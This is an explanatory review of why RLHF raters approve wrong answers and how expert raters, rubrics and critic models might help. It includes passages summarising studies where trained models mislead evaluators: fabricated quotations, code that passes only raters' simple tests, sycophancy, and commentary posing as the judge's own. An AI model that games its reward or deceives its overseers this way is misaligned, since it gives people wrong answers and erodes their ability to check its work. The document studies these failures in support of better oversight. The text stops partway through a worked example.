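# Expert raters, rubrics and AI critics as remedies for misled human evaluators

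## How raters come to approve wrong answers, and how the error is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most popular method for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers pay people, called raters, to judge the model's outputs, then train the model to produce outputs that such people would rate highly. A rater approves an output by judging it correct or good. Determining whether the output is actually correct requires a better standard, such as a full suite of software tests or an expert with unlimited time. When an answer looks right but is wrong, the rater approves it, and training makes such answers more common.

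To keep raters from being misled, developers hire raters who know the field, replace the overall verdict with a rubric (a list of separate criteria), or give raters a second model that points to likely faults. How much each remedy can help depends on what goes wrong without it.

### From ratings to a trained model

Most ratings are comparisons. The rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers have reduced even an eight-step scale to A or B before training. The chosen answer can still be wrong, because the rater only judged it better than the other one. Lambert also lists unintended preferences that raters bring into the data: for long answers, certain formatting, good openings and agreement with the user.

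Training needs far more verdicts than people can give, so developers next fit a reward model, a model that predicts human ratings. In its usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, it gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and puts the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The developer adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The fit includes no measure of correctness. If raters pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one seven times in ten, a perfectly fitted reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

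Finally the developer trains the model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy, to raise its score without straying too far from how it wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal outcome of this step. The trained policy π gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)),

where π₀ is the policy before training and β measures how hard the training pushes. Training, on this account, reweights what the model could already write. It follows that a trait of answers becomes more frequent exactly when, among the answers of the old policy, the trait has a positive covariance with the weight e^(βr). The trait that concerns Shapira and colleagues is sycophancy, agreement with a user's false belief, but their theorem holds for any trait, including "wrong in a way that raters miss". Their link from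 biased ratings to a biased reward assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model of unlimited capacity, so collecting more ratings of the same kind is no cure.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 50% of the old policy's answers are right, 40% are plainly wrong and 10% are wrong but convincing. Let the reward be the share of raters who would approve: 0.8 for right answers, 0.1 for plainly wrong ones and 0.9 for convincing wrong ones. With β = 3, the formula gives a new policy whose answers are 73% right, 7% plainly wrong and 20% wrong but convincing. Training has made the model right more often, but it has also doubled the share of convincing errors. The raters' judgment is unchanged, yet they now approve 69% of the wrong answers they see, up from 26%, because training has removed most of the plain errors they used to catch.

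Real reward models fairly often favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then drew several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, drawing more answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Because the model was told to write the agreeing answers, the 30 to 40% figure measures how often the reward favours agreement, not how often a model would agree without being told to.

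### The experiment of Wen and colleagues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how RLHF affects human raters, distinguishing three rewards. The oracle reward is correctness, as a full test suite or a panel of experts with no time limit would determine it. The human reward is the judgment of an individual rater with limited time. The proxy reward is the automatic substitute used in training, normally a reward model. They measured how the oracle and human rewards change as training raises the proxy reward.

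The study used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model answers a question from the QuALITY dataset about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments). It chooses between two answers and writes an argument for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined which answer was correct. In the second, the model writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS collection. The program counts as correct only if it passes every unit test for that problem, 34 on average. The study used Llama-2-7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for the programs, both small models with about seven billion parameters.

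The question task used two reward models as proxies, a task-specific one trained on human verdicts on arguments about such passages and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. Because there were too few human ratings of programs to train on, Wen and colleagues simulated a rater for the programming task. Their raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on their own simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite.

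The raters had relevant skills and a financial reason to try. Those judging the passage task were 35 native English speakers from the freelance platform Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per item and could consult the passage. Those judging the programs were ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering and all experienced in Python. They had ten minutes per item and could write and run tests. A trial round had reduced the groups from 45 and 20 by removing careless people and those who simply agreed with the model. Raters earned $3 for a right verdict on a passage and $1.50 for a wrong one, and $9 for a right verdict on a program given with full confidence. For each task, they judged the model's outputs on 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them. They stated their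 confidence that each output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval.

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings, but the ratings changed a good deal. In the table, the error rate is the share of all verdicts that were wrong, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved.

| Setting | Approval | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
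|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rate did not rise because the model failed different questions. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

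Raters made more errors after RLHF even though they worked about as hard, and the increase was not confined to a few gullible people. They used their full three minutes on the passages in both conditions, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the individual raters in the three settings. The evidence is weakest for programming, where 90% means nine people out of ten (p = 0.049).

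The raters' written reasons show why they approved wrong answers. On questions about the passages, both versions of the model tended to invent evidence, but the earlier version's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and raters found the later version's more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the later version fabricated a quotation full of economic statistics, and the rater cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The later version also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and it argued consistently for one option, whereas the earlier version sometimes began with A and finished with B. Raters also approved wrong answers with full confidence more often when they judged the later version.

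In programming, incorrect programs from the later version could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas those from the earlier version typically failed the first. In one example, the program that fooled the rater passed 26.8% of the full test suite, while the one the rater caught passed 58.3%. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters gave up reading them and relied on tests, which training on the proxy had taught the model to pass. The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

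Wen and colleagues also tried an automatic detector called a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models Wen and colleagues studied.

### How far the result holds

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two domains, raters of one skill level and yes-or-no verdicts. The time limits matter especially for the passages, because three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully.

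More serious doubts concern the training runs. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the reward model for the question task never received the passage. It was given only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could not tell a true argument from a plausible one. The policy received the passage cut to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o, when asked, judged that the cut text was not enough to settle the question in about 86 to 88% of cases. In those cases the policy could only guess an answer and argue well for it. When they re-ran the original set-up, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

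Chandna and colleagues then fixed the general-reward setting by giving both models the whole passage, moving to the newer Llama 3.1, and having the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of the proxy rising while correctness fell did not return. They found a milder version of the same problem in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem statements reached the policy incomplete. A cap of 384 tokens on the policy's output may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

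Wen and colleagues answered that the flaws were part of the design, because real raters also lack the time to check long texts. This is a fair description of raters, but it is hard to reconcile with a paper that presents its pipeline as standard practice and, as Chandna and colleagues point out, does not mention the missing passages. Their critique is also limited, because they repaired one setting out of three and did not repeat the human study. They do not dispute the general claim that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

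The QuALITY figures are therefore probably too high as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does to raters. They are still good evidence of how people rate outputs that training has shaped to look right, because the raters, passages and time limit were real, whatever happened in the training code. This second use is the important one for testing whether a remedy helps raters against such outputs.

Later work points the same way, though less directly. *Machine Bullshit*, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) in full citation form, would add little beyond its central pair of numbers:

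 after RLHF, more than 80% of responses earned a perfect rating from the evaluator, a 48% increase on the baseline, while all four kinds of misleading language under study became more frequent in its marketplace benchmark.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used much stronger models, with an AI judge in place of human raters. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which saw no answer key. In the plain version of this training, accuracy peaked and then fell while reward kept rising, and the judge grew steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The trained model had learned to insert commentary that posed as the judge's own, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was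 30% complete. The judge's written assessments meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The problem was worse when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, which is how the field collects most of its ratings. The judge saw the whole problem, so the objection to the QuALITY runs does not apply. But it was a small language model, and the evidence on human raters still comes mainly from Wen and colleagues' work with 7B models.

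### The arithmetic of approval

Three quantities describe a set of ratings. Let c be the share of outputs that are correct, f the false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that raters approve) and n the false negative rate (the share of correct outputs that raters reject). Approval is then

a = c(1 − n) + (1 − c)f.

The approval-correctness gap is a − c, which equals (1 − c)f − cn. The share of approved outputs that are correct is c(1 − n)/a, and the overall error rate is (1 − c)f + cn.

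In this example, c = 0.5, n = 0.2, and f rises from 0.41 to 0.65, about the change Wen and colleagues found with the task-specific reward model. The value of n is an assumption for illustration.

| | f = 0.41 | f = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, a | 0.605 | 0.725 |
| Gap, a − c | 0.105 | 0.225 |
| Correct share of approved outputs | 66% | 55% |
| Error rate | 0.305 | 0.425 |

A developer who tracks approval sees a 12-point improvement, but the model is exactly as good as before. An approved answer is now only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

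The gap alone is a poor measure of rater error, because wrong approvals and wrong rejections can cancel out. With c = 0.5 and f = n = 0.4, approval is 0.5 and the gap is zero, yet 40% of verdicts are wrong. Tossing coins would also produce a gap of zero here. A low f alone doesn't show that raters judge well either, since they can lower f by rejecting more of everything. If f falls from 0.41 to 0.30 while n rises from 0.2 to 0.5, with c still at 0.5, the correct share of approved outputs drops from 66% to 62.5%. Evaluating a remedy therefore requires both f and n.

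The formulas also imply that, if correctness does not change, the rise in the error rate minus the rise in approval equals 2c times the rise in n. In the headline figures of Wen and colleagues, that difference is 15.6 − 6.0 = 9.6 points with the task-specific reward model. If about half the answers were right, raters therefore also became about ten points more likely to reject a right answer (counting "unsure" as a rejection). For programs the two rises are almost equal, at 14.4 and 14.3 points, so nearly all of the increase in error comes from a rise in f.

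### Why more raters may not help

Taking the majority vote of several raters reduces random error, the slips that one rater makes and the next does not, but it can worsen systematic error, the mistakes that many raters make on the same kind of output. If each of nine raters independently approves a certain wrong answer with probability 0.3, the majority approves it only about 10% of the time. If that probability is 0.7, the majority approves it about 90% of the time. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers are easy ones, which each rater approves with probability 0.1, and 40% are hard ones, which each rater approves with probability 0.7. A single rater then has a false positive rate of 0.34, while a panel of nine has a rate of 0.36 and costs nine times as much.

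Under the reweighting formula, an error that only some raters miss earns less reward than one that nearly all of them miss, so training pushes errors towards the second kind. In the programming data of Wen and colleagues, raters' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 but with the oracle reward at only 0.49. If raters' errors were independent given whether a program is correct, their verdicts should correlate with one another at about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. The much higher observed figure is a sign that raters shared errors. Kenton and colleagues met the same problem with their AI judge. They sampled it eight times per solution and averaged the votes, but the policy still exploited it. Eight samples from one model do, however, share more blind spots than eight people would.

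Agreement among raters does not show that they are accurate, and developers often do not publish even their agreement figures. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of the major RLHF papers, which found that most of the papers' methodology sections gave no agreement statistics.

Each of the three remedies targets a different source of systematic error. Expert raters are supposed to supply missing knowledge. A chemist, for example, may see at once that a reaction cannot run, where lay raters would be misled by the prose. A rubric replaces general questions such as "Is this a good answer?" with specific ones such as "Does the program handle an empty list?", which mostly keeps length and confidence from affecting the rating. A critic model points out possible faults, on the assumption that the rater could recognise them but will not find them in the time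 available. The QuALITY raters could all read but lacked the time to find the right paragraph, so a pointer to it would probably have helped them more than expertise in literature.

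## Domain experts as raters

A developer whose raters approve wrong answers can hire subject experts, such as chemists for chemistry, lawyers for contracts and engineers for code. An expert may already know the right answer and reject any that contradicts it. If not, she may know which errors are common in such answers and look for those first. She may also be able to check the answer by running a test, redoing a calculation or consulting a reference work that a lay rater would not know to use.

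Expert raters can still lack time. A mathematician with ten minutes cannot redo a proof that took a colleague a week, so she has to judge it largely by how it reads. Experts can also be inattentive, or swayed by a confident tone and a tidy layout. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment knew Python, yet they approved nearly half of the incorrect programs a model wrote after RLHF. What a developer gains from experts therefore depends on whether the raters were failing for lack of knowledge.

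### Questions that outsiders cannot answer

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) came close to isolating the effect of knowledge. Specialists wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not settle them. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field answered 65% correctly, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised in hindsight. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could use the web freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

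These people answered questions, whereas raters judge answers that a model has already written, so their scores give only a rough idea of how well they would rate. If anyone who didn't know the answer picked an option at random, the outsiders knew the answer to (0.34 − 0.25)/0.75, or 12%, of the questions, and the specialists to 53%. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that a rater who knows the answer always judges correctly, and that one who doesn't approves 70% of answers, whether right or wrong.

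| | Knows the answer | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 12% | 62% | 26% |
| Specialist | 53% | 33% | 14% |

On these assumptions expertise roughly halves both kinds of error, and specialists still approve a third of the wrong answers.

The outsiders in *GPQA* were highly trained in neighbouring sciences, so their 34% accuracy also shows how experts perform just outside their specialty. Even with a doctorate in physics and half an hour on the web, they scored only nine points above guessing in chemistry or biology. The gap between experts and outsiders is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, since the question writers were aiming for questions that outsiders would fail.

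### Errors that a careful lay reader could catch

People can check the answers to most questions they ask a chatbot without a doctorate. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers look for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, such as how to make sloe gin. Five models wrote the texts, sometimes under hidden instructions to sound authoritative, or to sound cautious and unsure. The crowdworkers were native English speakers with perfect approval records on the recruitment platform Prolific, and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers annotated a sample of 300 outputs themselves, about 60 in each of the five styles they tested.

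The table gives the share of outputs, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error. The last column is calculated from the other two. It assumes that the researchers were right, that their sample was representative, and that every error the crowdworkers marked was real, an assumption that favors the crowdworkers.

| Style of the output | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Wrong outputs the crowd approved, at least |
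|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |

The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs in a sample of 60 and probably means nothing. The difference between the groups is far too large to dismiss this way. It also remained when Hosking and colleagues collected several verdicts on each output and used the most common one.

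The researchers had no special knowledge of sloe gin, however. They were careful, they knew what the study was about, and they could take their time. The crowdworkers earned £0.60 for checking a pair of texts for seven kinds of error, and their median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. They missed most of the places where a text contradicted its own prompt, such as a summary that misreported a news article, although finding these errors requires no outside knowledge. The crowdworkers found such an error in 5.0% of ordinary outputs and 2.6% of authoritative ones, while the researchers found one in 15.2% and 19.3%. The comparison is therefore mainly between careful and hurried reading, and a developer could probably close much of the gap by paying lay raters to spend more time. On the *GPQA* questions, however, extra time helped people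 without the relevant knowledge very little.

The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem. In an earlier round of the same study, crowdworkers passed more than 97% of the attention checks, in which one of the two responses belonged to a different prompt. Their agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, which Hosking and colleagues consider good. But the attention checks also revealed a halo effect: crowdworkers marked the misplaced responses as factually wrong more often, although being paired with the wrong prompt does not make a response less true. They expected errors in responses they already thought were poor, and a good first impression presumably has the opposite effect. Ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive a response sounded.

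The study used the researchers' own verdicts as the standard, so it measures only how far hurried raters fall short of careful ones. It cannot show whether tone also swayed the researchers, or how accurate their verdicts were.

### Judging a whole research paper

A single wrong fact is easier to judge than a long piece of work, which can have different kinds of faults, some much more serious than others. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested how well experts judge long work. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents worked for six days, with $3,000 to spend on calls to the model. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions and were about the best-informed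 raters one could find, then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

They rejected both, with grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. Their confidence was 4 and 5 out of 5.

In their written reviews, the experts drew on several kinds of knowledge. One agent had to design a detector for changes in a model's input data. It tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who knew the problem, called this a "huge leap" and could name the earlier papers that the agent's method repeated. David Africa objected that the other agent seemed to have hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

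The agents could consult several automatic reviewers while they worked. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts. The others were harsher, and their reports contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But those reports listed the fatal flaws alongside numerous minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight, adding caveats when they should have started again. The human experts also recognised which flaws were fatal, a difference that Kirgis and colleagues describe as one of prioritisation.

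Hosking and colleagues warn that asking raters to explain their scores is unlikely to reveal all of their biases. They based their list of errors on a study in which crowdworkers and specialists justified their scores for long answers. The reviewers of the agents' papers had obvious biases, because they knew that an AI had written the work and each had already answered the question in his own way.

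The study also included no good paper. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they therefore cannot tell whether the automatic reviewers recognised poor quality or would have rejected anything. The human reviewers' rejections of the two bad papers are likewise consistent with a false positive rate of zero, but do not show how often these experts would reject good work. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of Claude, ended in much the same failures, so it did not provide a good paper for comparison.

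Few developers can find raters who have spent months on the exact question they are judging. The raters they can hire are closer to ordinary conference reviewers. Conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, and many papers go to people who are inexperienced or work on other topics. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

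The two figures describe the same disagreement. If each committee accepts 25 papers in 100 and they disagree on 25, then each accepts 12 or 13 papers that the other rejects, which is half of its total. The committees agreed on three decisions in four, but mostly on papers that both rejected. A developer who trains a model on the outputs that raters approve depends on agreement about what to accept, which was much lower.

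### Disagreement among experts

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI measured how often experts agree about professional work. Their benchmark consists of tasks from 44 occupations, each with a product such as a legal document, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts in the occupation compared unlabelled products, some by human professionals and some by AI models. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The expert's score H was 1 for preferring the model's product, 0 for preferring the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two experts was

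1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

averaged over pairs of experts and then over products. It came to 70.8%. Experts choosing at random would have reached 50% if they never declared a tie, and 56% if they used the three verdicts equally often.

Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If one product really is better, each expert picks it with probability p, their errors are independent, and there are no ties, then 70.8% agreement means p² + (1 − p)² = 0.708, so p ≈ 0.82. If the experts share some of their errors, the same agreement implies lower accuracy.

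Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose output experts could more easily tell from human work. Experts will probably disagree more as models improve, even if their judgment is as good as before. Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time. That is within about five points of the experts' agreement with one another, but coming that close is easier than it sounds because the experts agreed only modestly.

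Some of this disagreement arose because the experts considered structure, format and appearance as well as correctness. These also affected the ranking of models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and stood out for layout and appearance, whereas GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, which meant following instructions and calculating correctly. Appearance is a legitimate criterion for a slide deck, but a developer who trains on these verdicts rewards it along with correct figures. Even when experts take an hour over each comparison, their verdicts don't separate the two.

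The psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* agreed far less. Three of them rated 360 responses that four language models had written to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. They used eight five-point scales with a written description of each point. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising on examples. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters or error. It ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI, to 0.295 for "active listening". For correctness, meaning conformity with clinical evidence, it was 0.204. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor agreement.

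These numbers make the psychiatrists look further apart than they were. The intraclass correlation falls when the responses are similar in quality, even if the raters differ little, and responses from current models probably are similar. In absolute terms, the ratings deviated by about half a point on average. The study also had no lay raters, so it cannot show whether experts agree more or less than other people.

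On the boundaries scale, though, the disagreement was large and easy to explain. One psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses. Of the 170 responses that a colleague gave a 4, the first psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. The strict psychiatrist said in an interview that high marks were reserved for responses that reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was content if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They disagreed because they held different views about what an AI should do for a person in distress, not because either had overlooked something in the text.

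The researchers take this as evidence of a conflict that better measurement cannot resolve, which seems too strong for the boundaries scale. That scale combined two questions: whether a response states that it comes from an AI, and whether it should. The two psychiatrists would surely have agreed on the first, which is a question of fact, but they disagreed on the second. Correctness is harder to split in this way, partly because psychiatry has few tests that could settle a dispute. In field trials of the DSM-5, the standard manual of diagnoses, chance-corrected agreement between clinicians ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the disorder, and one meta-analysis found clinical judgment only marginally better than chance at predicting suicide. Raters cannot be more certain than the knowledge in their field allows. Consistent with this, the psychiatrists differed more about responses to hallucinations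 and suicidal thoughts than about responses to attention disorders.

Averaging ratings helps with only some of this. If a single rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With the pooled figure of r = 0.269, three psychiatrists reach 0.525, as the study found, and it would take nine to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for excellent reliability. The average of nine would be stable, but if they disagree about values, it would be a compromise between their standards that possibly none of them would defend.

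A developer therefore has to find out what a disagreement is about before deciding how to handle it. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the disagreements in human-labelled comparison data into four broad classes: unclear tasks, taste in style, views on when a model should refuse, and errors. Only the last class involves raters who were wrong. A reward model's training data doesn't include the class, so the model learns the same difference in scores whether the outvoted raters missed a mistake or wanted something shorter.

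A human reader cannot tell the class from the votes alone either. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students of computer science judge 720 pairs of responses twice, once by scoring each response and once by choosing the better one. The two formats divided the students on mostly different pairs, with an overlap of only 0.25 between the two sets. A student's preferences matched across the formats just 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option. The instructions were deliberately vague, which will have added to the inconsistency. Even so, a split vote is weak evidence that an item is a matter of taste, since the same people might have agreed if asked differently. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend first removing the noise through sound annotation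 practice, then treating only the remaining disagreement as information about what people want.

Replacing lay raters with experts does not by itself eliminate disagreement. According to earlier work by Gordon and colleagues, cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, expert labels often fail to settle disagreements among crowdworkers and introduce new ones that reflect the experts' professional outlook.

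### Errors in material that experts have checked

To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need a gold label for each output, a verdict they treat as true. These labels usually come from experts, or from tests that experts have approved. Two recent audits found many more errors in such labels and tests than their makers had expected.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model has to change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 from 1,699 candidate problems. Three software engineers reviewed each candidate, and OpenAI removed those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. In February 2026 it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, an audit of the 138 problems in the set that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six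 experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

Of the 138 problems audited, 59.4% had serious flaws. In 35.5%, a correct program could fail because the tests required an implementation detail that the description did not specify. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function named get_annotation, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because flawed problems are more common among those that models fail. But it corresponds to about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed.

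The original engineers were no doubt competent, but a test that is too narrow looks reasonable to someone who has the original solution in mind. The flaw becomes visible when somebody solves the problem another way, and by 2026 models had produced many alternative solutions.

The second case is FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI also commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, which found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a new version on 12 June, after a human review. According to the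 changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

If the early subsample was representative and both counts cover the same kinds of error, the second reviewers had found only about one in eight of the errors. The most likely explanation is that they spent too little time on each problem. Checking such a problem properly means solving it, which takes hours. A reviewer who does not spend that time can only judge whether the solution looks right, as a lay rater does with a shorter text.

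Faulty gold labels make accurate raters look worse than they are. Suppose 50 of 100 programs are correct, but faulty tests fail 10 of the correct ones, so the gold labels count 40 programs as correct and 60 as wrong. A perfect rater approves all 50 correct programs, including 10 of the 60 labeled wrong, and so has a measured false positive rate of 17%. A rater who makes the same mistakes as the tests has a measured rate of zero. As raters improve, a larger share of their apparent errors comes from the gold labels, so comparing good experts with one another requires cleaner labels than comparing experts with crowdworkers.

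### How far experts reduce wrong approvals

None of these studies reports error rates for both experts and lay raters on the same outputs, measured against an independent standard. How far experts close the gap between approval and correctness therefore has to be inferred, and it depends on the task. For specialised questions that a search cannot settle, the *GPQA* results suggest that experts would greatly reduce false positives, perhaps by half. For everyday factual claims, lay raters with more time and better incentives might do nearly as well as experts. For work that takes hours to verify, such as a FrontierMath problem, experts need enough time as well as knowledge. Where experts dispute the standard itself, as the psychiatrists did, there may be no agreed set of wrong answers from which to calculate a false positive rate.

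The benefit of expert raters also depends heavily on matching them to prompts. A pool of chemists will receive questions from branches of chemistry that few of its members know. In the *GPQA* conversion, the illustrative false positive rates are 33% for a specialist and 62% for an outsider. If 40% of the prompts go to someone from the wrong specialty, the pool's false positive rate is 0.6 × 33% + 0.4 × 62%, or about 45%. The developer then pays expert wages for every rating but gets only 60% of the improvement that perfect matching would give.

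Training would widen the difference between the two groups of prompts. For a model that starts with half its answers wrong, the reweighting formula of Shapira and colleagues gives a wrong share after training of about 17% on prompts that reach a specialist and about 41% on prompts that reach an outsider. This calculation uses the same kind of reward and the same β as the earlier example. The figure for outsiders is optimistic, because the calculation treats all wrong answers to a prompt as equally convincing.

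Letting raters decline prompts outside their specialty would prevent some of this, but it would leave obscure topics with few or no ratings. It also relies on raters recognising the limits of their competence.

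## Rubrics and checklists used by human raters

A rubric lets a developer use an expert's knowledge without having the expert read every answer. The expert writes once what a good answer to a prompt must contain and what it must avoid, and raters check each answer against the list. A rater who doesn't know the subject can often tell whether an answer makes a particular statement.

### From one verdict to a list of criteria

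Rubrics for professional questions usually come from people in the profession. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues at Scale AI had 182 lawyers and finance professionals write 1,100 questions for *PRBench* (2025), similar to those they meet at work, each with a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria. A second expert reviewed and edited the drafts. Each criterion had to test exactly one thing, have a true-or-false answer that most readers would agree on, and include everything a rater needs to judge it. Together, the criteria had to cover all aspects of a perfect answer without penalising the same mistake twice.

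Because each criterion includes everything the rater needs, people without the expert's knowledge can apply it. For a question about bank liquidity, one criterion is that the response defines the liquidity ratio as high-quality liquid assets divided by 30-day stressed net cash outflows. A rater who has never heard of this ratio can check the formula, but would struggle to apply a criterion that said only "defines the liquidity ratio correctly".

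The expert also gives each criterion a weight. In the scheme of Akyürek and colleagues, she first picks one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number between −10 and 10, excluding zero. Negative weights go to faults, such as discussing a tax provision that does not apply to the case. The rater answers yes or no to each criterion. If w is a criterion's weight and I is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the answer's score is

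s = (sum of w · I over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1, and one with serious faults can score below zero. This scoring formula comes from HealthBench, an earlier benchmark of health conversations.

Experts can write the criteria before or after seeing the answers. For *RubricBench* (2026), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no items from the instruction alone, so that no one could tailor the list to an answer they liked. Two people worked on each rubric separately, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. This makes the list more objective, but the writers have to anticipate errors they have not seen, and the reviewer may delete a criterion that only the better-informed writer thought of.

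Another kind of rubric lists types of error, such as omissions or wrong terminology, and raters use the same list for every output. So nobody has to write new criteria for each prompt or foresee particular mistakes, but raters have to recognise the mistakes themselves.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn. Answer A is friendly and well organised. It says to cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes, take off any rings, cover the burn with cling film, and see a doctor if it is larger than a hand. It also recommends holding ice against the skin to limit swelling, but ice can injure the skin further. Answer B gives the same advice in three blunt sentences but leaves out the rings and the ice. Raters who don't know that ice can harm a burn might give A a 6 and B a 5 on a seven-point scale.

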